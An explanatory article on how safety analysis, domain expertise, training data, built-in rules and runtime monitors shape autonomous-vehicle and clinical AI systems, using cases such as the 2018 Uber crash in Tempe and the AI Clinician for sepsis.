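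In *CV-HAZOP*, the largest such exercise in computer vision, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues used the method to decide which situations test data should cover. Nine computer-vision experts spent a year on the analysis and listed more than 900 possible hazards, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. A road-vehicle team can save much of that effort by reusing the published list. But the team would still need people who know its streets, because vision experts are better placed to think of reflections and lens faults than of how passengers behave at a bus stop.

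### A brake released too soon

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, starts from what a system does and works back to the causes. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For a car's command to brake for a pedestrian, they are:

- The car brakes when nobody is there and a lorry is close behind.
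- The car does not brake when someone is in its path.
- The car brakes too late.
- The car stops braking too soon.

Suppose a passenger gets off a bus and walks round the front of it to cross the road. An approaching car sees her step off the pavement and brakes, but the bus then hides her. The car speeds up again just before she walks out into its lane. An analyst could trace this unsafe action back through the system:

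1. The decision component released the brakes because the object database no longer contained the passenger.
2. The database had deleted her because the detector had not reported her for one second. At 1.5 metres per second, she needs 1.7 seconds to pass a bus 2.5 metres wide.
3. The developers had chosen a limit of one second because it gave the best score on their test recordings.
4. The score was misleading because annotators labelled only visible people. When someone disappeared behind a bus, the label ended, and the person who came out counted as someone new.

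The recordings must therefore follow each person while they are hidden from view, and the person must keep the same identity throughout. The longest hidden periods should last at least four seconds, because an older person walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 3.1 seconds to pass the bus. The developers also have to change the one-second limit, since better data alone would not stop the database from deleting her record.

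A HAZOP of single images would probably miss this fault, because every image could have a correct box around every visible person. STPA has weaknesses too. It produces many scenarios that are hard to rank, as Abbaspour and colleagues note, and it doesn't provide a way to determine how many recordings of hidden pedestrians are enough. An analyst who looks only at the finished car may also stop at the second step and blame the database.

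Two newer versions of STPA therefore include the development process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that engineers cannot fully detect causes in data collection or training by observing failures in operation. Its method, DeepSTPA, also models each stage of development as a control loop. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies a similar idea to end-to-end driving systems and traces unsafe actions to causes such as poor data quality and annotation. Both methods still need people with domain knowledge, such as the fact that passengers walk round the front of buses.

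### When experts come in late

Many teams have consulted domain experts only after a model failed. The best-known evidence comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), for which Google researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries between May and July 2020. They looked for "data cascades", in which a data problem causes a series of harmful effects later in a project. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 43.4% had experienced one that resulted from inadequate expertise in the field where the system would be used.

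One participant had worked on a model that predicted where poachers would strike. When the team deployed it, wildlife patrollers said the predicted places were wrong. The team worked with the patrollers and learned that its data did not include most of the poaching attacks. The mistake could have done harm, because if the patrollers had concentrated their few resources on the predicted places, poachers could have moved elsewhere.

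Test records from the same source would have lacked the same attacks. Sambasivan and colleagues report that wildlife teams had to find out afterwards where poaching usually happened, where the water sources were, and whether a person in the records was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. Patrollers could have provided much of this information before anyone trained a model.

The figures do not measure how common such failures are in autonomous vehicles. Only four participants worked in public safety, a category that included landslide detection and traffic violations as well as self-driving cars, and one worked in robotics. The percentages come from participants' reports about their own projects, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. Cascades from inadequate expertise affected four of the 16 participants in the United States but 19 of the 37 elsewhere,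 where most teams had to collect their data from scratch.

Having experts collect data does not help much if they don't know what the data are for. In one Indian health project, 25% to 30% of recordings were too short to use until the team explained to doctors why the length mattered. In another case, field workers became more careful after getting immediate feedback on data quality. But nurses and patrollers often collected data on top of their existing work, without adequate pay, so a team that wants good information from them has to budget for their time.

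### Where pedestrians cross: the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
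|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane, to predict where it would go. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The woman was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

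Uber had the knowledge to question this design. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators to expect them. There was also evidence of the risk at the site, where a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath and four signs directed people to the crosswalk. Crash statistics would have been a worse guide, because the road's ten-year record listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries.

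However, the decisive fault in the software was probably that it discarded an object's past positions every time the classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. Adding jaywalking to the list of goals would not have fixed that. The missing goal affected only objects classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified her as one. Even without a goal, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross if it had classified the person consistently and measured their movement. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

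Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car would have been over 75 metres away, and it needed about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph at its maximum automated braking. The estimate is Uber's own, but the distances make it plausible that the car could have stopped.

The NTSB instead named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. If she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. The investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing inattention. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The woman's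 drug-impaired decision to cross and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

Other design choices removed safeguards that could have made up for the wrong prediction. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. If a crash then seemed unavoidable, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The company had no staff with a background in safety management, whose job would have been to notice how these decisions worked together. Knowing that people cross there could help only if someone told the software team and asked what the car would do.

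### Defining unsafe treatment for sepsis

A better example of collaboration is the AI Clinician, the experimental system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs fail. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. The reward depended only on whether patients were alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

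That reward did not indicate which individual decisions were dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore applied AMLAS, the safety-case method from the stop-sign example. Over several rounds, expert clinicians helped define four hazardous situations based on giving too little or too much of each treatment. The team turned these into exact conditions and counted how often doctors' decisions in the records met them.

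| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Little or no fluid and no blood-pressure drug | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of blood-pressure drug | 3% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

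The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made such decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 records. The original system chose them in 20,079 and the retrained one in 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. Clinical judgement gave the safety engineers a way to count hazardous decisions and the developers a way to train the system to make fewer of them.

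The 12% shows that the system partly learned the rules, but not that it would save lives. The researchers counted hazardous decisions in the same records they used for training, and did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. They also chose the 30 points by trial and error and gave all four hazards the same penalty, although untreated low blood pressure may well be more dangerous than an excessive dose of fluid. Clinicians could also help to decide how heavily to penalize each hazard.

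Nearly three-quarters of the doctors' hazardous decisions fell under the table's first rule, so the comparison depends heavily on the definition of low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues used a mean pressure below 55 millimetres of mercury, but there is no clear threshold, and doctors have traditionally aimed for more than 65. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that a single target now looks inappropriate and that the balance between fluids and drugs is still under debate. Festor and colleagues sensibly repeated the comparison of doctors and the original system with a range of thresholds. The system made fewer hazardous decisions in three of the four situations, and there was no significant difference in the fourth.

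Some decisions the researchers counted as unsafe were probably deliberate. Doctors may raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, or leave low pressure untreated in a dying patient. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment doctors had limited or withdrawn, but expected that some remained. Records may also omit things a doctor can see. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that hospitals cannot record electronically. A system without such information could recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

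Four rules also leave out many hazards. Festor and colleagues mention, for example, the danger of giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. They had not yet tested the system in a hospital, and a bedside trial could reveal further problems, such as doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice.

### What experts miss

The sepsis researchers' experts disagreed about a number, so the researchers could test a range of thresholds. Disagreement about individual cases is harder to handle. In the data cascades study, a practitioner working on credit assessment estimated that 10% to 15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong, and said that two people could judge the same claim differently. A model trained on those decisions learns the errors along with the expertise. Teams can ask experts to judge cases separately and record their reasons before discussing them, so that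 the most senior person's view is less likely to become the label.

Experts can also overlook hazards that people have never had to deal with. An experienced driver might warn a team about black ice or drunk pedestrians, but would be unlikely to mention a woman pushing a bicycle, because people recognise her at once. The Tempe software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Experts therefore need to see the system's mistakes as well as a description of what it should do. One engineer in Habibullah and colleagues' study expected to begin with a rough set of requirements and learn from real-world testing exactly how the car should behave. Another thought cars would end up in situations no one could have predicted.

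Consulting experts late makes both problems worse. Sambasivan and colleagues found that teams mostly approached experts when a model was not working as intended. By then, a correction could mean collecting new data, relabelling old data or withdrawing a system already in use. If an expert notices before data collection begins that the plan omits night crossings, the team only has to change the recording schedule.

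It is still uncertain how much difference domain experts make. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed practitioners about past projects, and Festor and colleagues followed a single system, so neither study compared teams with domain experts to similar teams without them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a study of language-model development, notes that most research covers separate activities such as labelling or evaluation. Little is known about how expertise enters a team's daily work. For a fair comparison, researchers could give several teams the same operating conditions and budget, assign experts to half of them, and count the serious hazards each team missed.

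Sambasivan and colleagues think early AI progress without domain experts came from problems that large quantities of data could solve. They recall a joke attributed to Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. They think the lesson does not carry over to rare or subjective cases.

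## Building in domain knowledge or learning from more data

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about whether to build in domain knowledge or have the system learn it from data. Some build in traffic rules, maps, physical limits and formulas for safe distances. Others train one large neural network to drive directly from sensor data, and expect it to learn the equivalent of those rules from large and varied recordings.

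Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, argued for a single network in a talk. When there is a puddle in a car's lane, a rule to avoid puddles conflicts with a rule to stay out of the oncoming lane, so engineers need a third rule to resolve the conflict. The right choice also depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the road is visible. Separate components also lose information. A detector that reports only "bird ahead" leaves out the leg movements that show whether a chicken is about to cross. In City AM's *Wayve*, a representative of the British company Wayve calls hand-coded rules "brittle".

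Engineers who favour building in domain knowledge point out that a system doesn't need to learn every fact about driving from examples. A car's stopping distance, for instance, can be calculated from its speed and its brakes. A reviewer can also read a rule, compare it with the law and test whether the car obeys it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour the company because of its head start. Neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying blog post gives crash or failure rates for the systems Waymo rejected.

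### A penalty in the training loss

Engineers can build in a rule by making the model pay for breaking it during training:

total loss = data error + λ · rule violation

The data error measures how far the model's driving departs from the recordings, and the weight λ sets how much the rule matters. Suppose the human drivers in the recordings follow other cars at 20 metres, but a rule asks for 30. If g is the gap the model chooses, between 20 and 30 metres, and the loss squares both errors, then

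loss = (g − 20)² + λ · (30 − g)²

The loss is smallest at g = (20 + 30λ) / (1 + λ). A weight of 1 gives a gap of 25 metres, 4 gives 28 and 9 gives 29, but no finite weight gives the full 30. A penalty proportional to the shortfall, λ · (30 − g), gives the full 30 metres once λ reaches 20. Somebody has to choose the weight in both cases, and if it is far too high, the model may learn to satisfy the rule in useless ways, such as hardly moving.

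The penalty applies only to the scenes used in training, so the model may still break the rule in other scenes. Even in familiar scenes, a penalty does not guarantee that the model will follow the rule. The retrained sepsis system still chose almost 19,000 hazardous treatments despite a 30-point penalty for each.

When Wang and colleagues adapted their Boston driving policy to Singapore, they also combined rules and human driving in a sum, but they made the rules the main objective and used human driving to set a penalty. The car gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty, with a weight of 0.08, was for departing from the policy learned in Boston. Cars trained from scratch without that penalty reached their goals almost every time, but they moved less like human drivers.

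### A limit on the output

A constraint limits what a model can output. Hydra-MDP, a planner that won a driving challenge in 2024, chooses its path from a list of candidates, which numbered 16,384 in one recent study. If engineers list only paths that a car can physically follow, the model cannot choose an impossible turn, even on a road unlike any in its training data.

Even with this constraint, the planner can choose badly, since a drivable path can lead through a red light. The list may also lack a manoeuvre that the car needs. Elluswamy showed a Tesla reversing to make way for a bus, which a planner with only forward paths could not do.

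### A separate check on following distance

Engineers can add a check that overrides any dangerous action the model proposes, without changing the model itself. The best-known set of rules for this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines safe distances by formula. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, rather than that it will never be in one.

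For a car following another in the same lane, the safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the rear car is still accelerating at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_r, which *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) defines as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while the front car makes an emergency stop at b_f.

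Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second and a is 2 metres per second squared. Engineers assume braking rates of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The safe gap is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps that gap but an assumed braking rate is wrong.

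| Actual braking (m/s²) | Gap needed | Result with a gap of 58 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear 4, front 8, as assumed | 58 m | The rear car stops just in time |
| Rear 3, front 8 | 86 m | It hits the front car at 47 km/h |
| Rear 4, front 10 | 66 m | It hits the front car at 28 km/h |
| Rear 8, front 8 | 16 m | It stops with 42 metres to spare |

The second row could occur if the rear car is on a slippery stretch while the front car brakes on dry tarmac. A difference of 1 metre per second squared turns a safe stop into a serious crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the same-direction rule prevents collisions, but it takes the braking rates as given, so somebody who knows tyres, loads and winter roads has to supply them. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the formula so that engineers can describe how each car's speed falls over time instead of using one constant rate. This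 is more realistic but requires more knowledge about each vehicle.

Very cautious values also have drawbacks. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that the formula can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision. On a busy motorway, other drivers will move into a 58-metre gap, and each time the car must slow down to open a new one.

The formula also cannot protect against a car or lorry that the system has failed to detect.

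### One network from sensors to driving

An end-to-end model has no hand-written step between sensing and driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a simple example. The model takes a camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as "turn in 40 metres", and outputs 15 points that mark where the car should be over the next three seconds. Training compares these points with the path a human driver took, so nobody has to label pedestrians or lanes.

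Many systems called end-to-end keep some intermediate steps. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish between systems that still detect objects and predict their movements, systems without any explicit perception task, and newer systems built on vision-language models, which are networks trained on very large collections of images and text. Developers train these models further to produce a driving path, sometimes with an explanation in words.

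General training may help with situations that driving data rarely cover. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A system that checks only for free space might drive past, while the vision-language part of Waymo's model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to take another route. However, vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time and not good enough at judging space on their own, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo therefore pairs that part of its model with a faster network that combines camera, lidar and radar data.

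A network trained end to end can easily learn misleading correlations because it receives so much input. By Elluswamy's rough count, 30 seconds of input from a Tesla's eight cameras and other sensors amounts to two billion tokens, or units of data, which the network must reduce to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that additional data become more useful if the network also has to predict how the scene will develop, which gives it far more to learn from than the driver's actions alone.

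### What more data has bought

Naumann and colleagues trained their model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The average error in the car's planned position after three seconds fell to 0.91 metres. If the error at 16 hours counts as 1, the curve they fitted for h hours of data is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 · h^(−0.396)

By this curve, 512 times as much data cut the error by about 42%. Cutting it a further 5% would take another 273,000 hours of data, and even unlimited data would cut it by only about 7%, because the first term does not depend on h. The estimate may be optimistic, since an earlier fit to the smaller datasets predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

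The limit is partly due to the small network, since a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data. But in two simulated motorway scenarios, where the model steered the car, more data stopped helping after 256 hours, and the car still left the road about once a kilometre. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings rarely show how to recover after drifting to its edge. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding recovery manoeuvres to the data, but someone has to think of these manoeuvres and generate them.

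Waymo's researchers had better results in simulation. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving and found that failures kept falling along a regular curve as computing power for training increased. A failure meant a collision, or much more or much less progress than a human driver made. Other components supplied the model with the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the positions of other road users, so it did not have to work these out from camera images. That may explain much of the difference from NVIDIA's result, but the two studies also used different networks and simulators.

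Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best driving model for a given amount of computing was about one-fiftieth the size of a comparable language model. They suspect that driving models need more data to learn uncommon kinds of driving. *STELLAR* (2026), which trained large networks to detect objects in three dimensions, did not find the strong, steady gains seen in language models. It attributes this to the limited quality of automatic labels and to how similar most driving is.

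The choice of data matters so much because most driving is alike. In Naumann and colleagues' dataset, 92% of the driving was lane keeping and only 3% was lane changes, and performance on lane changes improved more slowly. Elluswamy says that Tesla's cars could record about 500 years of driving a day. At that rate they would produce the extra 273,000 hours in an hour and a half. But he calls most of that driving boring, and Tesla collects only what it has identified as interesting, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

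Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned this choice into a calculation. They sorted recordings into groups, for example by city, and ran small trials to estimate how much n more clips from group i would improve the model's driving score:

gain = aᵢ · (1 − e^(−n/τᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the most the group can contribute, and τᵢ determines how quickly the gain from additional clips shrinks. If τᵢ is 1,000, the first 1,000 clips provide 63% of the possible gain and the next 1,000 only 23%. The software keeps taking clips from whichever group is expected to add the most next. A model trained on its selection matched one trained on all the available data, with 42% fewer clips.

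### New cities and rare events

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes using one model to drive in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining or detailed maps. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities and only sparse data from another 47%. The total later passed 500 cities, according to a release from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

These drives show that a model trained on varied data can cope with streets it has never seen, but not that it can do so unsupervised. A person supervised all 10,000 hours of driving in the first 90 cities, and in its account, Wayve does not say how often that person had to intervene. Local data still helped when Wayve moved from Britain to the United States. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system approached its British performance after 500 hours of American driving.

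The Singapore map that Wang and colleagues used in place of local recordings helped mainly by keeping cars on the road. The Boston policy left the road in 36% of attempts before it practised on the map and in 0.9% afterwards. A policy that imitated human drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios reached its goal 55% of the time, compared with 87% to 94% for versions that had practised on the map without seeing any local drivers. Practice on Boston's roads helped much less. However, the Singapore map lacked some places, such as kerbside parking, and could not show local driving habits.

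Better training methods can help without any local information. *RoCA* (2025) gave a planner trained in Boston an added component that models uncertainty. The modified planner's collision rate in Singapore was less than half that of the original, without adaptation to the city.

The public evidence on how autonomous systems handle rare events consists mostly of single examples. Elluswamy showed a clip of a Tesla braking for a car that was changing lanes strangely, before that car skidded into a barrier. Engineers probably had not written a rule for that movement. The clip shows that the system can react well to such an event, but not how often it does. Developers could provide that rate by reporting every encounter of a given kind, including those that went badly.

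### How rules and learned behaviour fail

| Cause of failure | Example | How engineers might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete rule | Uber's software expected pedestrians to cross only near crosswalks | Hazard analysis, or comparing the rule with recordings |
| Conflicting rules | Avoiding a puddle means entering the oncoming lane | Searching for scenes in which no action satisfies every rule |
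| Wrong value in a rule | The formula assumes better brakes than the car has | Measuring braking in all the conditions of use |
| Thin data | Recordings contain few recoveries from the edge of a lane | Letting the model drive in simulation |
| Misleading pattern in the data | The model brakes for something that merely accompanies the real hazard | Changing one detail of a scene at a time |

Engineers can usually repair a faulty rule once they have found it, although the repair may create a conflict with another rule. Faults in a learned detector are harder to trace, and an end-to-end model extends this problem to the whole driving task. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research, says in Maginative's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos* that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". In other words, engineers cannot check each part separately and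 combine the results into an argument about the whole system.

Elluswamy replies that a single network need not be a black box. Tesla attaches probes to it that reconstruct the scene in three dimensions or express its reasoning in words. The probes help engineers find errors. If the reconstruction lacks a pedestrian, for instance, they know where to start looking. But a pedestrian in the reconstruction does not prove that the pedestrian's presence influenced the network's decision to brake, so a safety case would still need tests of the driving itself.

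### Hybrids on the road

Few developers now rely on hand-written rules alone. Tesla announced in 2023 that it would switch to end-to-end learning, an approach Wayve was already using (Fortune, 2025). Waymo has replaced many specialised models with fewer, larger ones. In its 2026 post, Waymo says that data should determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors", which sounds similar to its rivals' view.

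The remaining disagreement is mainly about what should surround the learned driver. Waymo trains its model end to end but also has it output objects, their attributes and the road layout, which other software can inspect. Detailed maps are another input and are most helpful in poor visibility. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, so it is not the simple, readable check that the RSS formula would provide, and it needs separate evidence that it works.

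NVIDIA sells carmakers a similar combination. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. The announcement reproduced by Self Driving Cars 360 calls the safety functions deterministic and rule-based. The Mercedes-Benz CLA combines end-to-end driving with a conventional safety system in this way, according to a summary on daily.dev.

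In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe the Simplex arrangement, in which a monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a conventional backup when a safety condition is about to fail. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the backup by established methods, so the safety argument no longer depends on the learned part. Rueß and Burton think that such workarounds suit only a rather small class of automated functions. Where stopping is dangerous, the backup also has to drive well enough to reach a safe place.

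A check adds less safety if it fails in the same situations as the learned driver. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 km, and the check catches 99% of them. Dangerous paths then get through once every million kilometres. But if a fifth of them involve objects that neither the driver nor the check sees, the check catches 99% of only the other four-fifths, and a dangerous path gets through about every 48,000 km. Giving the check its own radar or lidar could therefore improve safety much more than adding rules.

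### Where the knowledge goes

Learning from more data has removed the need to build in some kinds of domain knowledge. Nobody has to describe how a chicken moves its legs, and Wayve's drives suggest that a car can often manage without a detailed map. Recordings contain plenty of information about how things look and move.

Developers of learned systems still have to decide which outcomes are acceptable, but they now do so when they select data, design rewards and plan tests. Dimlioglu and colleagues' software chose its clips without an expert, but it chose them to raise a score that combines nine measures, including collisions, traffic lights, driving direction and comfort. People who know driving had decided what to measure and how to combine the measures. If the score ignored the distance to cyclists, adding clips of cars passing them safely would not raise it. Wang and colleagues made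 a similar decision when they gave collisions and leaving the road the same penalty. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real street it would penalise touching an empty verge as heavily as hitting another car.

Moving domain knowledge from written rules into training data or rewards makes it harder to review. A regulator can read a rule about passing cyclists, but a preference for certain clips, or a weight in a reward, affects the car's behaviour only through training. Developers can partly make up for this by recording why they chose each weight and each kind of clip, and by testing the resulting behaviour against the rule they had in mind.

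Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of the work, and it depends on the same kind of judgement. To test a new version of its software, Tesla generates an artificial copy of a scene that an older version handled badly. In one case, the older version had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog. The copy left out a stop sign, which Elluswamy said was not an important detail. He was probably right for a test of how much room the car gives a pedestrian, but the copy would be useless for testing whether the car stops at the junction.

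## Finding missing conditions after deployment

Developers often learn that a condition is missing from their data when a drive goes wrong and someone notices. Tesla, for example, could generate its artificial test scene only after someone had noticed such a drive. The first sign may be a car behaving strangely in front of a bus driver or a police officer.

### From a report to a revised safety case

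Suppose a road worker holds up a stop sign on a pole, and a self-driving car drives past it. The developers can learn from the case in six steps:

1. A person or a runtime monitor flags the case. The worker may complain, or software in the car may save the recording.
2. Engineers replay the recording through the chain from camera to brakes to find where it went wrong.
3. They change a requirement. The earlier list of six features covered rain, fog and damage to the sign, but not what holds the sign up.
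4. They collect and label images of hand-held signs and retrain the detector, or they rewrite a faulty rule.
5. They repeat the tests.
6. They revise the safety case, because its claim that the list of conditions was complete has turned out to be false. Other claims may rest on the same list.

The later steps depend on a correct diagnosis. If the detector missed the sign, more training images may help. If it detected the sign but the car drove on because its map showed no stop line there, more images won't fix the failure.

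By the time the team repeats the tests, the reported recording has probably gone into the training data, so the team needs to test the detector on hand-held signs that are not in that data. By the 3/p rule, the detector must find about 150 of them without a miss to show that its miss rate is below one in 50. The team must also rerun the old tests.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the stated limits of the operational design domain (ODD). If a car's makers allow it to drive in up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the rain sensor's reading with that limit. But the monitor covers only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. A rain sensor, for example, doesn't measure the depth of water in an underpass.

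A second type uses the learned component's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each class k a probability pₖ, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

If the classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes, the entropy H is 1 bit. If it gives one class 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.08. The monitor raises an alarm when H passes a limit. But the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever is in the image, so a classifier trained only on cars, buses and lorries may label an elephant a lorry with 99% confidence. Teams can also train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, though networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

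Monitors for unfamiliar inputs compare each image with the training data. An inner layer of the network turns the image into a list of numbers z, and the monitor calculates how far z lies from the average μ of the training images. One common measure is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where the matrix Σ describes how much the numbers vary among the training images and how they vary together. A small deviation counts for a lot if the training images hardly differ in that respect. The team sets the alarm limit with familiar images that it has held back, for example at the distance that 5% of them exceed.

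The table shows how each monitor would probably respond to five scenes.

| Scene | ODD limits | Uncertainty | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain above the stated limit | Alarm | Possible alarm | Possible alarm |
| An elephant on the road | No alarm | Possible alarm | Alarm |
| A bright new mural beside the road | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| A half-hidden pedestrian whom the detector misses | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
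| An ordinary school bus that the car is about to pass illegally | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The uncertainty monitor does not flag the missed pedestrian because a detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports, as in YOLO11m's night tests. In the school-bus scene, every object is familiar and correctly labelled, but the car then takes the wrong action. Catching that error would require a separate check that compares the car's planned action with traffic law.

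### When almost every alarm is false

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, and that makes even a good monitor hard to use. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames but also raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
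| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(unfamiliar | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

A camera taking 30 frames a second would set off this monitor about 1.5 times a second, so a car that braked at each alarm could not drive. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Raising the alarm limit achieves that, but it also makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar frames.

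Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out isolated false ones, as it did with the phantom stop signs. But the mural stays in view for two seconds, so it will set off the monitor every time a car goes down that street until the team adds it to the familiar images.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them. If the car only saves a recording, an engineer may find it worthwhile to check 54 clips to find one unfamiliar scene. But a fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would produce about 220 million flagged frames daily, so software has to group similar frames and pick a few from each group for people to review. If the car instead brakes hard or stops, the monitor may cause more danger than it prevents.

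### Fallbacks and the danger of stopping

A car that leaves its known conditions can slow down and keep a longer gap behind the vehicle ahead, choose another route, send a question to a remote assistant, pull over, or stop where it is. Operators can also keep the whole fleet off certain roads in advance. No response is always safe, so engineers have to choose one for each condition.

Stopping in a fast lane can be an unsafe fallback. A driver approaching at 108 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 56 km/h. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to include somewhere else to land.

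Traffic is slower on city streets, but a whole fleet may stop there at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars halted in the middle of San Francisco streets during a power cut in 2025, and that at least 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April 2026. In the San Francisco case, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. Together, the stopped cars blocked people who needed to get through, though each car may have been safe where it stood.

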